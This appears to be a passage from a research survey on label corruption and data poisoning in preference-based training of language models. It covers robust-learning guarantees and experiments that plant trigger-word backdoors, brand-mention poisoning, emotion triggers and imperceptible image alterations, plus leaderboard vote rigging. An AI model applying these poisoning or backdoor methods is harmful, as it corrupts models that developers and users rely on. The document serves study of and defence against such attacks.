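An annotator reads the prompt and both responses before choosing a label, like an online adversary that moves last. Guarantees that depend on hiding the learner's choice therefore don't apply here, but He et al. and Di et al. give guarantees that allow for an adversary that sees it. The annotator otherwise knows much less than the theoretical adversary. If 40 contractors divide the work evenly, each sees about 2.5% of the pairs. Annotators also would not normally see the learner's current estimates.

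Experiments with public leaderboards give some idea of how much that missing knowledge would help an adversary. On LMArena, users compare responses from two anonymous models, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their votes into a ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes voters who work out which models wrote the responses before they vote.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated dishonest voting by adding up to 10,000 votes to a dataset of about 100,000 real comparisons of 55 models. In one strategy, the voter recalculated the whole ranking for each possible vote and chose the one that helped the favored model most. This raised models by up to 20 places. In a simpler strategy, the voter supported the favored model whenever it appeared and otherwise voted for the worse of the two models. This raised models by up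 to 15 places and lifted 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the better-informed strategy. Knowing the whole dataset thus helped fairly little, although ranking 55 models is much simpler than training a reward model on text.

Coordination between annotators matters mainly because it raises the corruption budget. In the theory, one adversary controls all the corruption, so ten annotators with a shared plan are no worse than one annotator with ten times as many labels.

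The publisher of a fixed dataset comes closest to the adaptive adversary, because they can read every pair before release. But a developer may combine the dataset with other data that the publisher has never seen. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proves that, when the target is an algorithm that selects relevant features, attackers who know all the training data are stronger than attackers who know only its distribution. In some of the experiments, however, attackers who knew 20% of the data did hardly better than those who knew none.

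Subsampling offers little protection against a publisher whose attack does not depend on the exact sample. If 1,000 of 100,000 pairs are poisoned, a random 10,000 will contain about 100 poisoned pairs, which is still 1%. A theory of one-time corruption also leaves out things the publisher can do, such as testing models trained on the first release before preparing the second.

Users who rate a chatbot's answers know the least about the training data, but they may still influence it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love" reactions from Meta AI users, without major filtering. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who could write prompts and rate the answers but could not write the answers. With 200 poisoned examples in a training set of 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a false statement about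 an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. When the attacker could also supply the answers, the rate reached 97%.

The effect on open-ended answers depended on the attacker's goal. In a dataset of the same size, poisoning led the model to write insecure code in 60% of open-ended tests. False claims appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers, even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned.

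Users can also do damage without giving any false ratings. Fleisig and colleagues added copies of existing votes in a language where a given model did well. With extra comparisons in Hungarian, one model rose from 33rd place to 18th. They flipped no labels, so the corruption budget measured in flips was zero. In Blanc and Valiant's framework, a label-flip guarantee assumes that no attacker can change a prompt. If the adversary may add records, adding 10,000 votes to 100,000 counts as corrupting about 9% of the dataset.

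### When the model keeps changing

Users of a model that is retrained repeatedly can also watch how it changes and adjust their behavior. The equivalence theorem doesn't cover this, since it concerns an adversary that reacts to a sample, not to a series of models. In online theory, the adversary sees the learner's past choices, so the theory does cover users who time their false ratings by watching the model, as long as the true quality of each response stays fixed.

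Users who change what they ask for in response to the model are harder to deal with. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) argues that ordinary regret then loses much of its meaning. Ordinary regret compares the learner's choices with better ones as if everyone else would have behaved the same, although better choices might have changed their behavior. *Policy regret* accounts for those changes.

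No algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against every adversary. For instance, an adversary might permanently lower rewards if the learner's first action is A, which the learner can't foresee or undo. If the adversary remembers only a limited number of recent rounds, the learner can achieve policy regret of order T^(2/3), or about 2,150 for 100,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that the adversary's response stabilizes once the learner has kept the same policy for long enough. This assumption may fit ordinary users, who respond to the current version of a chatbot, but not an attacker who keeps records of every version.

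Apart from this feedback loop, the theory accounts for adaptivity well. Its adversary can read the whole dataset and replace complete records, which covers a dishonest annotator or publisher, who usually knows less. Misjudging the budget can be more serious. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study how to decide which of two known distributions produced a dataset. In this problem, adaptivity helps the adversary no more than a slight increase in ε would. But for some pairs of distributions, the test can fail completely, however much data it has, if the true ε is even slightly higher than the value it was designed for.

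## Guarantees for learning from corrupted preferences

Most of the guarantees described so far are for numerical rewards. Preference labels instead record which option won, and one flip reverses the result. Theorists adapted bounded corruption to these labels first for learners that collect comparisons as they go, and later for learners that train on a fixed dataset.

### Flipped labels in online comparisons

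Di and colleagues study a contextual dueling bandit in which an adversary sees each pair and its true label before deciding whether to flip the label, and can flip up to C labels over T rounds. In an earlier model of corrupted dueling bandits, the adversary had to act before the learner chose its pair, which doesn't fit an annotator who reads both responses before labeling them.

As in a linear contextual bandit, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. After each round the learner looks for weights θ that satisfy, apart from a small stabilising term,

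Σ wᵢ (σ(φᵢ·θ) − oᵢ) φᵢ = 0.

Here φᵢ is the difference between the features of the two responses in round i, oᵢ is 1 if the label favors the first response and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the comparison's weight. Flipping a label changes oᵢ by one, so it shifts the sum by wᵢφᵢ. The learner limits that shift by giving a low wᵢ to comparisons it is uncertain about, as He and colleagues do for numerical rewards.

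The regret is of order d√T/κ + dC/κ, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is 1/κ times the bound for numerical rewards, where κ is the smallest slope of σ over all possible reward gaps. The slope is 0.25 when the rewards are equal, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6.

False labels do more harm where the curve relating the reward gap to the probability of being preferred has a small slope. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare two equally good responses and an adversary flips three votes. The estimated reward gap moves from 0 to about 0.01. If the true gap is 6, the better response should lose only two or three votes in 1,000. Three flips against it roughly double its losses, and the estimated gap falls from 6 to about 5.2.

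With d = 10, T = 100,000 and C = 300 as before, and ignoring constants, the clean term is about 30,000 and the corruption term about 29,000 if reward gaps never exceed 2. The maximum possible regret is 400,000, since this version of regret adds up the shortfalls of both responses. If gaps can reach 6, the maximum rises to 1.2 million, and each term exceeds it. Di and colleagues also give a refined algorithm that removes κ from the clean term, which then falls to about 16,000. The corruption term still contains 1/κ, so the bound still exceeds the maximum regret when gaps can reach 6.

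They prove that the dependence on d, T and C is close to the best possible. In their experiments, the algorithm had lower regret than existing dueling bandit algorithms under several types of false feedback.

### Judging a policy by its worst outcomes

Regret normally compares policies by their average reward. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) instead uses conditional value-at-risk, a policy's average reward in the worst fraction α of its runs (the worst 1% when α = 1%).

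In each of T episodes, the learner carries out a sequence of actions, and an annotator compares this run with a fixed reference run. An adversary sees each honest label and can flip up to C labels across all episodes. The learner knows C. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the labels so far and chooses the policy with the best score under the most favorable of them, which encourages it to explore. After observing the run, the learner sets the comparison's weight before it receives the label, so the adversary can't use the current label to influence that weight.

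The regret bound is of order (d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα). At α = 1, the measure is ordinary average reward and the bound has the same form as that of Di and colleagues. At α = 1%, the measure averages only the worst 1% of runs. The first term is then 10 times as large and the corruption term 100 times as large, so 300 flips add as much to the bound as 30,000 would for average reward. This is because an error confined to the worst 1% of runs barely changes the average over all runs but has its full effect on the average over those runs.

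If the learner must also find out how its actions affect the environment, the bound has another term that does not depend on C. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the method consistently had lower regret when it weighted the comparisons than when it did not.

### Fitting the most plausible pairs

For fixed datasets, Mandal and colleagues consider an attacker who inspects all N pairs and then rewrites up to εN of them, changing labels, responses or both. They call this the "Huber contamination model", but Huber's adversary produces its bad examples without seeing any data. By the usual definitions, their attacker is adaptive. Their guarantee is therefore stronger than the name suggests, because it also covers an attacker who changes as many pairs without reading the dataset.

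The learner estimates rewards by *trimmed maximum likelihood*, which looks for the reward function and the subset of (1 − ε)N pairs that fit each other best. Checking every subset would take far too long, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the (1 − ε)N pairs that the current rewards fit best and refitting the rewards to those pairs, until the fit stops improving noticeably. Because the attacker may also have altered the responses, the learner rescales the features and filters out extreme values before estimating the rewards.

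In the earlier example of 100 votes on one pair, honest annotators split 73 to 27, which implies a reward gap of about 1. If an attacker flips 10 votes, the count becomes 63 to 37 and the estimated gap falls to 0.53. Trimming then drops the 10 least plausible votes, all from the minority, which leaves 63 to 27 and raises the estimated gap to 0.85.

If the attacker flips 24 votes, the count is 49 to 51 against the better response. The least plausible votes are now those for the better response, so dropping 24 leaves 25 to 51. The estimated gap is then −0.71, and trimming has made the learner more confident in the wrong order. Trimming therefore helps only when the remaining votes still favor the better response.

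Next, the learner builds a confidence set of all the reward functions that fit nearly as well as its estimate. For single responses, their average log-likelihood per label may be lower than the estimate's by up to 6ε√d plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. The first term doesn't shrink, and it can be large. If annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, a perfect model's average log-likelihood per label is only about 0.25 higher than that of random guessing. At ε = 0.5%, the first term is 0.03√d, which exceeds 0.25 once there are more than about 70 features, so the confidence set includes the reward function that rates all responses equally.

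Finally, the learner chooses a *pessimistic* policy, one whose worst-case reward across the reward functions in the set is highest. If the data put the reward of one response between 1.5 and 2 and that of a rarer response between 0 and 4, the learner picks the first because its worst case is better. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the learner measures each policy against a fixed reference policy.

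### Three bounds on the loss

How much a policy can lose depends on how well the clean data cover the relevant responses. In the table, H is the number of steps in each example (one for a single chatbot response). The formulas leave out constants, logarithms and a factor for the slope of σ.

| What the clean data must cover | Bound on the loss | Gain from cutting ε from 0.5% to 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
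| Every direction, with strength at least ξ | (H³ + √(Hd)) ε^(1−o(1)) / ξ | About 43-fold |
| Every direction in which the target policy differs from the comparison policy, to within a factor a | H²d√(aε) + H^(5/4) d^(3/4) (aε)^(1/4) | Little more than 3-fold when ε is small |
| The average features of the target policy's responses, with coverage ratio ν | νH²d^(3/2)√ε | 10-fold |

The exponent 1 − o(1) in the top row means the loss is nearly proportional to ε. The precise factor is ε · e^√ln(1/ε), so a hundredfold reduction in corruption improves the bound only about 43-fold. With this much coverage, the learner can skip the confidence set and use its estimated rewards directly.

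The fourth root in the middle row comes from the search for the least favorable rewards. The algorithm decides which way to move by changing the rewards slightly at random and comparing the estimated values of the resulting policies. Corruption distorts those values, and dividing their differences by a small step magnifies the error. Mandal and colleagues avoid this in the bottom row by also estimating the average features of the best policy's responses, which give the search direction directly.

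All three bounds require restrictive conditions. The top one applies only if ξ is at least 5ε. When feature vectors have length at most 1, ξ can't exceed 4/d, so ε can be no more than 0.8/d. At ε = 0.5%, that allows at most 160 features. If the clean data miss a direction entirely, ξ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. The other two bounds need very large datasets. With 10 features, ε = 0.5% and constants ignored, the fourth-root bound requires about 800 billion pairs and the square-root bound about 400 million. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts.

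Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations, in a large grid world with linear rewards, and leave tests on language models to future work.

### Bad labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every pair its own error term, δ. Their method, R3M, sets the probability of the recorded label to σ(r_better − r_worse + δ). When a label is surprising, training can raise δ to treat it as an annotator error instead of changing the rewards. A penalty of λδ keeps δ at zero for most pairs.

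The best adjustment is the larger of 0 and ln(1/λ − 1) − (r_better − r_worse). With this adjustment, no label can produce a correction larger than λ. In the earlier example with rewards of 2 and 1, the correction was 0.27 for an honest label and 0.73 for a flipped one. With λ = 0.5, the honest correction stays at 0.27 and the flipped one falls to 0.5. With λ = 0.2, both are 0.2.

The cap removes the extra influence that a flipped label normally has. But R3M cannot distinguish flipped labels from honest ones to which the model assigns a low probability, perhaps because they concern a rare kind of request, so it caps the influence of those too.

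The theory covers a finite table of prompts and responses. If s of the n labels are bad, the average squared error in the estimated rewards is at most a constant times (s + m)/n, where m is the number of entries in the table. When s is no larger than m, the error is of the same order as with clean data. The error vanishes as the dataset grows only if s grows more slowly than n. This condition holds if the number of bad labels stays fixed at 300, for example, but not if it stays at 1% of the dataset.

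However, the theorem gives no reason to prefer R3M to ordinary training, so the case for R3M depends on its experiments. The theorem sets the penalty weight at 1/n on a loss averaged over n pairs, which corresponds to λ = 1 for each pair. At that value, any adjustment adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss, so every δ is zero and R3M becomes ordinary maximum likelihood.

Bukharin and colleagues first trained three simulated robots on preference labels generated from the true rewards, with several kinds of error added. One kind made labels less reliable when the two runs being compared were closer in quality. Another simulated a shortsighted annotator who gave too much weight to the most recent moments of each run. R3M outperformed standard RLHF on all three robots under every type of error.

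They also combined R3M with DPO to train the language model Llama-2 7B on dialogue and summarisation, with Claude 3 as the judge. R3M did better than plain DPO both when they flipped labels at random and when they added no errors. They take the second result as a sign that the original datasets contain a small share of bad labels. That is plausible, but limiting the influence of surprising labels might also help when annotators honestly disagree. These tests all simulate human error, not an attacker with a particular goal.

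### Removing the pairs that could matter most

Yang and colleagues' method for DPO, Trim-K, removes the K pairs on which a flipped label would have the largest effect, without trying to find which labels are false. K is an upper limit on the number of flips, so it serves as the corruption budget C.

The method relies on a property of log-linear models, in which the probability of a response is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features. Let v be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. DPO's loss on the pair is −ln σ(z), where z is the model's implied reward gap. The gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises as the weights change, is

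−β(1 − σ(z))v.

Swapping the label turns v into −v and z into −z, so the gradient becomes

β(1 − σ(−z))v = βσ(z)v.

Subtracting the original gradient gives

βσ(z)v + β(1 − σ(z))v = βv.

The terms containing z cancel, so a flip changes the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. With β = 1, a flip changes the gradient from −0.27v to 0.73v when the implied gap is 1, and from −0.05v to 0.95v when the gap is 3, a difference of v in both cases.

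A defender can therefore score each pair by β times the length of v before training. Flipping a label reverses v but doesn't change its length, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't change the scores. Trim-K drops the K pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest.

Dropping pairs biases training even when no label is corrupted. If feature vectors have length at most 1, v has length at most 2, and one pair's gradient has length at most 2β. Removing K of N pairs takes away at most 2βK/N from the average gradient. Dividing by N − K instead of N then gives the remaining pairs more weight, which adds at most another 2βK/N. The total clean bias is therefore at most 4βK/N. With K/N = 0.5%, this bound is 0.02β, or 1% of the largest possible gradient from one pair.

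The attacker may also have flipped K of the pairs that remain. This shifts the average gradient by up to 2βK/(N − K), or about 0.01β, which brings the total possible shift to 0.03β. Without a defence, the same number of flips could shift the average by at most 2βK/N, or 0.01β.

The guarantee is three times as loose with trimming as without it. Using the actual scores doesn't reverse this, because the shift without trimming is at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, and the bound for Trim-K already includes that amount as part of its allowance for clean bias. Trimming helps only if the true clean bias is far below its bound, which happens when the removed pairs mostly agree with the rest.

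Yang and colleagues bound the effect on the finished model by dividing the gradient shift by the curvature of the loss, which measures how strongly the data constrain the weights. This gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ. With 384 features, β = 1 and K/N = 0.5%, the bound is at least about 66. In their main experiment, a targeted attack on 30% of the labels moved an undefended model by only 0.289.

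### How Trim-K performed

That experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. A small, frozen text-embedding model supplied 384 features per response, and training adjusted only one weight per feature. Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 labels, which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. The table shows the KL divergence from a model trained on clean labels, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt, where lower is better. The penalty in some rows pulls the weights toward their starting values.

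| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K does best when the attacker flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. It then discards all 48,000 false labels, and the remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data. Trimming entirely clean data in the same way produces the same divergence.

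The targeted attacker chooses flips that together push the model toward a particular bad policy, so the direction of v matters as well as its length. Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and discarded nearly 28,000 honest ones, and the model ended up further from the clean one than with no defence. Adding the penalty reduced the divergence to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130, so trimming contributed little of the improvement.

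The bottom row shows an existing method that assumes flips are random and independent. It was the best defence against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, where its divergence was nearly four times that of plain DPO. A defence against noise can therefore make a deliberate attack much more effective.

Yang and colleagues also ran smaller targeted attacks on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, and measured divergence from the clean model over two candidate responses. With 5% of labels flipped (300 pairs), plain DPO diverged by 0.010 to 0.015 and Trim-K with the penalty by 0.024 to 0.039, so the defence increased the divergence. With 20% or more flipped, the defended models were closer to the clean model than plain DPO was on all three datasets.

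K is also hard to choose. In another test with 20% of labels flipped, the researchers tried several values of K and selected the one that brought the model closest to a reference model trained on clean data, which a real defender would not have. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice was K = 0 in eight of nine runs.

For a neural network whose inner layers also change, the shift from a flip depends on the current weights rather than being a fixed βv, so a pair with a low score at the start may become important later. Yang and colleagues have begun testing small nonlinear models, but their guarantees don't cover these models.

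### What each method assumes

| Method | Is the budget known? | Reward or policy model in the theory | What the attacker may alter | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di and colleagues | C known, or guessed in advance | Linear in known features | Labels | Dueling bandits with several types of false feedback |
| Ni and Lai | C known | Linear in known features | Labels | Sequential decision problems with four attacks |
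| Mandal and colleagues | ε known | Linear in known features | Labels and responses | A simulated grid world |
| R3M (Bukharin and colleagues) | Not needed, but λ requires tuning | A finite table, extendable to linear rewards | Labels | Three simulated robots; a language model with 7 billion parameters |
| Trim-K (Yang and colleagues) | K known | Log-linear in known features | Labels | 384 trained weights, up to 160,000 pairs |

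Language models do not easily satisfy the assumption of known features. Training normally changes the model's internal representation of text, so there is no fixed list of features to which the theorems could apply. Yang and colleagues satisfied the assumption by freezing the representation, but this leaves out most of what DPO changes in practice.

R3M is the only method that was used to train a full language model, and the errors added to the data were random flips. The targeted attack that defeated plain Trim-K has so far been tested only on models with a few hundred trainable weights.

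## Poisoning experiments on preference data

Researchers have rarely tested provable defences on full language models, but they have often attacked such models by tampering with preference data. In some experiments the attacker can only flip labels, while in others the attacker can edit prompts, write new responses or alter images. The theory mainly limits how many pairs an attacker may corrupt, but in these experiments attacks on the same share of pairs succeeded almost every time or hardly at all, depending on the model and the trigger.

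### A secret word in the prompt

To simulate their malicious annotator, Rando and Tramèr took about 42,500 comparisons in which Anthropic's annotators had chosen the more harmless of two responses. In a random subset, they added the secret word to the prompt and swapped the label. They then trained reward models built on Meta's Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and measured how often each scored the safe response above the harmful one.

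| Poisoned pairs | Share | With the word, 7B | With the word, 13B | Without it, 7B | Without it, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.3% | 76.3% | 73.1% | 76.6% |
| 212 | 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| About 1,280 | 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| About 2,130 | 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| 4,253 | 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% | 74.1% | 75.2% |

The fall from 75% to 44% mentioned earlier is the average for the two sizes. An accuracy of 44% is slightly worse than chance, so the reward model can no longer identify safe responses but has not fully learned the attacker's preference. The smaller model is right about 73% of the time without the word, so reversing every judgment when the word is present would give it an accuracy of about 27%. Its accuracy is close to that with 5% of the pairs poisoned, and poisoning more pairs makes little difference.

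Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same throughout, so a developer who tested only those would not notice the poisoning. Six other triggers, including one that was a single token long, worked about as well as the original word.

Poisoning the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, instead of random pairs, gave the attacker mixed results. When 0.5% of pairs were poisoned, the smaller model's accuracy on triggered prompts was 49%, a worse result for the attacker than with random selection. At 3%, the result was better for the attacker, with accuracy at 29% compared with 38% for random selection.

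### Why the second stage resists

Poisoning a reward model helps the attacker only if the chatbot trained with it writes harmful answers. Rando and Tramèr therefore used their poisoned reward models to train language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared the models' answers to 224 test prompts with and without the secret word. The backdoor appeared in the language models only when at least 5% of the pairs were poisoned, about ten times the share needed to disrupt the reward model.

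In the second stage, the attacker no longer chooses or labels the responses. The language model has to write a harmful response before the reward model can reward it, and a model that has already learned to be harmless seldom does. At a 0.5% share, only one training prompt in 200 contains the word, and the reward model barely favors harmful responses even to those prompts. Adding poison makes these prompts more common and increases the reward for harmful responses.

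Rando and Tramèr offer another explanation, that RLHF may resist poison because it already has to tolerate a lot of label noise from human annotators, who often disagree. But the reward model is the part that learns from those labels, and 212 poisoned pairs were enough to disrupt it. The lack of harmful responses for the reward model to reward seems a better explanation.

Poisoning 3% of the data was enough for the backdoor to work in two variations of the experiment. In one, Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for two passes over the prompts instead of one. The model then saw as many triggered prompts as in a single pass at 6%, yet the backdoor was weaker than after a single pass at 5%. They conclude that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of triggered prompts the model sees. In the other variation, the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder. The backdoor worked well on that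 topic but generalised poorly to other kinds of harm.

The attack relies on the developer using the same prompts in both stages. With fresh prompts in the second stage, the secret word would probably never appear, so the model could not earn a reward for responding to it. The attack also requires that nobody check the labels, and that the same person write a prompt and judge the responses to it. Anthropic collected the original dataset that way.

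When the backdoor survives, reinforcement learning makes it more general. Rando and Tramèr also trained models on the preferred responses alone, with 5% or 10% of them poisoned, and these models did not produce harmful responses to new prompts containing the trigger word. After PPO, the word triggered harmful responses even on prompts and topics not seen in training.

### Poison without a trigger

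In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a particular company, product or group positively or negatively, whatever the prompt. They had a language model write responses containing the desired mention, then added new pairs that favored those responses and left the existing pairs unchanged. They added 3,500 pairs to 349,000 from Stanford Human Preferences, and 2,000 to 44,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

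The 3-billion-parameter reward models were as accurate as before on ordinary pairs. But in nearly 90% of comparisons between a poisoned response and the one people had originally preferred, they scored the poisoned response higher.

For the second stage, Baumgärtner and colleagues used Best-of-N. An 11-billion-parameter language model generated 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on the selected responses. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. They counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions became more common over the rounds and ended up in at least 10% of answers.

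Best-of-N can amplify a rare behaviour quickly. The attack always succeeded if the model produced the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its responses before the first round. At that rate, more than 80% of sets of 32 responses contain at least one mention. If the reward model reliably picks a response with the mention, the mention becomes common in the next round's training data.

There is also no trigger, so every prompt gives the model a chance to earn the misplaced reward, whereas in Rando and Tramèr's attack only triggered prompts did. The experiments used different models and goals too, so they don't show that Best-of-N is inherently easier to poison than PPO.

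The attack is also easier to notice. In 10 of the 12 combinations with a positive sentiment, the final model mentioned the attack's target in at least 95% of answers, even when the prompt was unrelated. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they appeared in at most 3% of answers.

A clean reward model would have blocked much of the attack. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used one to choose among the poisoned model's responses, it rarely picked those containing the mentions the attacker wanted until they made up most of the responses. The researchers therefore recommend using separate sources of data for the reward model and for the language model's initial training.

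An earlier attack, RankPoison, changed only labels. As Baumgärtner and colleagues describe it, the attacker flipped selected labels so that the reward model favored longer responses, and the final model wrote longer answers. This attacker doesn't need to edit the text, because any two responses of different lengths can be labeled to favor the longer one.

### Backdoors through DPO

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran two attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters during DPO training. In the first, they added a short, ordinary question as a trigger to 3% of the prompts and edited the preferred responses to mention a brand or political topic. In the second, they added the trigger to 5% of the prompts in another dataset and swapped the preference labels to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions.

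Results of the first attack varied widely between models. On average over four targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in one 14-billion-parameter model and by less than 1 point in a 9-billion-parameter model from another developer. The choice of trigger mattered just as much. With the same model, brand and 3% share, the ordinary question raised the rate by 6 points and an out-of-place word raised it by 97.

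In the second attack, the trigger lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but honesty scores by no more than 12. Most models behaved almost normally without the trigger.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share between 0.01% and 5%, and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises roughly in proportion to the share. For one brand and the most vulnerable model, their fitted formula implies that a 1% share makes mentions nearly five times as common, but a 0.1% share makes them only about 17% more common. The small effect at 0.1% seems to contradict their conclusion that even minimal poison can have a substantial effect.

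Some backdoors also activated on triggers that were not used in training. In one test, Fu and colleagues used prompts that stated the current year and poisoned only the pairs dated 2024 or 2025. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts dated 2020 to 2023 and 27 on those dated 2024 or 2025. It scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year had appeared in training.

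A version of DPO designed for noisy labels gave almost no protection, reducing the average success of a label-swapping attack from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Another variant, IPO, which Fu and colleagues think may be less prone to overfitting, reduced it to 22.7.

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed trigger with an emotion. Their attacker adds angry sentences to violent requests and swaps the labels, so that the model helps angry users with violent requests. They generated about 4,700 angry sentences for training and tested the backdoor on a separate 560. It generalised to unseen sentences better than backdoors with fixed triggers. A developer can search the data for a strange word, but angry prompts are harder to single out because they also occur naturally.

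### Learning to rank and learning to write

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers poisoning of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on example answers, and reports success rates of 82% to 100%. DPO was much more resistant. With 10% of preference pairs poisoned to make models criticise AI whenever it came up, the attack succeeded in 30% of tests on a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 7% on a 7-billion-parameter one.

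Both models learned the false preference. After training, they gave the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from less than 7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that this had little effect on new answers because DPO rewards making one response more likely relative to the other. For example, if a model writes the attacker's response once in a million attempts and the neutral one once in 10,000, DPO can reverse the order by reducing the neutral response to once in 10 million, without making the attacker's response any more common.

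Rando and Tramèr found a similar gap. Their reward models learned to rank harmful responses higher at poison levels that left the finished chatbots safe. In both pipelines, corrupting a model's ranking of responses is easier than changing what it writes. Testing only the reward model, or only DPO's implied preferences, can therefore overstate how well an attack works.

These experiments don't show whether DPO is easier to poison than a pipeline with a reward model. DPO has no second stage in which the model must first generate the attacker's response, and Fu and colleagues got strong results with 3% of pairs poisoned. But their goal of inserting a brand name is easier than making a safe model harmful. A fair comparison would train both pipelines on the same poisoned pairs.

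### How much poison the theory requires

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) compares the two pipelines mathematically by calculating how many pairs an attacker must add to make the learner adopt a target policy. It assumes the attacker knows everything about the learner and can construct a pair with any difference in features.

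With no honest data, moving a log-linear model to a target model through DPO takes about 3.6λD² poisoned pairs. D is the distance between the starting model's weights and the target's, and λ is the strength of a penalty that pulls the model back toward its starting weights. With λ = 1, a target at distance 10 takes about 360 pairs, and one at distance 20 takes about 1,440.

Nika and colleagues conclude from such formulas that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to RLHF, as the target moves further from the starting model. Yang and colleagues cite Nika and colleagues' work as proof that an attacker may need a large poisoned set to mislead offline RLHF.

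If the dataset also contains honest pairs, though, Nika and colleagues' lower bound on the number of poisoned pairs needed to attack DPO falls by one for each honest pair, because those pairs might favor the target. For a target at distance 10, the bound reaches zero at about 360 honest pairs. For a dataset of 42,500 pairs, the comparison is informative only if the target is more than about 109 away. Nika and colleagues argue that real attackers' targets tend to be distant.

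An attacker who can only flip labels must use existing pairs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies this case for log-linear DPO, where each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, βv. The attacker therefore looks for a small set of pairs whose shifts add up to the one it needs. If that shift has length 10 and no flip contributes more than 2, the attacker needs at least five flips, and five are enough only if they all point in exactly the right direction.

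Yang, Xu and Lai give two algorithms for finding sets of K flips that succeed, and conditions under which no such set exists. In their tests on synthetic data and Stanford Human Preferences, success depended on how the pairs' feature differences were arranged, so the same number of flips can be harmless in one dataset and effective in another.

### True labels on altered images

Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attacked models that answer questions about images, without using any false labels. In one test, they wanted the model to call red traffic lights green. Their poisoned pairs show green lights, with "green" correctly labeled as a better answer than "red". But they altered the pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, so that training on these pairs would also push the model toward answering "green" for red lights. The trained model makes this mistake on unaltered photographs.

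In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO on 12,283 clean preference pairs plus poisoned ones. Random pixel changes and, separately, swapped labels on unaltered photographs of the target were tested for comparison.

| Attacker's goal | Added pairs, relative to clean pairs | Altered images | Random pixel changes | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call red traffic lights green | 2% | 98.0% | 1.0% | 98.5% |
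| Identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 2.5% | 83.8% |
| Call red cars blue | 5% | 66.5% | 0.0% | 64.0% |

Altered images worked about as well as false labels, and a reviewer who checked every label would find nothing wrong. In the main experiments, the attacker had the weights of the model the developer would train and used them to calculate the alterations. This access is realistic when developers start from a public model. Jian and Yang report that the attack can also transfer between models, so an attacker may not need those exact weights.

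### Which attacks the definitions cover

A guarantee against C label flips covers only attacks that leave prompts, images and responses alone.

| Attack | Prompt or image | Responses | Label | Flips only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Adds a secret word | Unchanged | Swapped | No |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reused in new pairs | Newly written | Set by the attacker | No |
| RankPoison | Unchanged | Unchanged | Swapped | Yes |
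| Fu and colleagues, brand mentions | Adds a trigger | Edited | Unchanged | No |
| Fu and colleagues, lower quality | Adds a trigger | Unchanged | Swapped | No |
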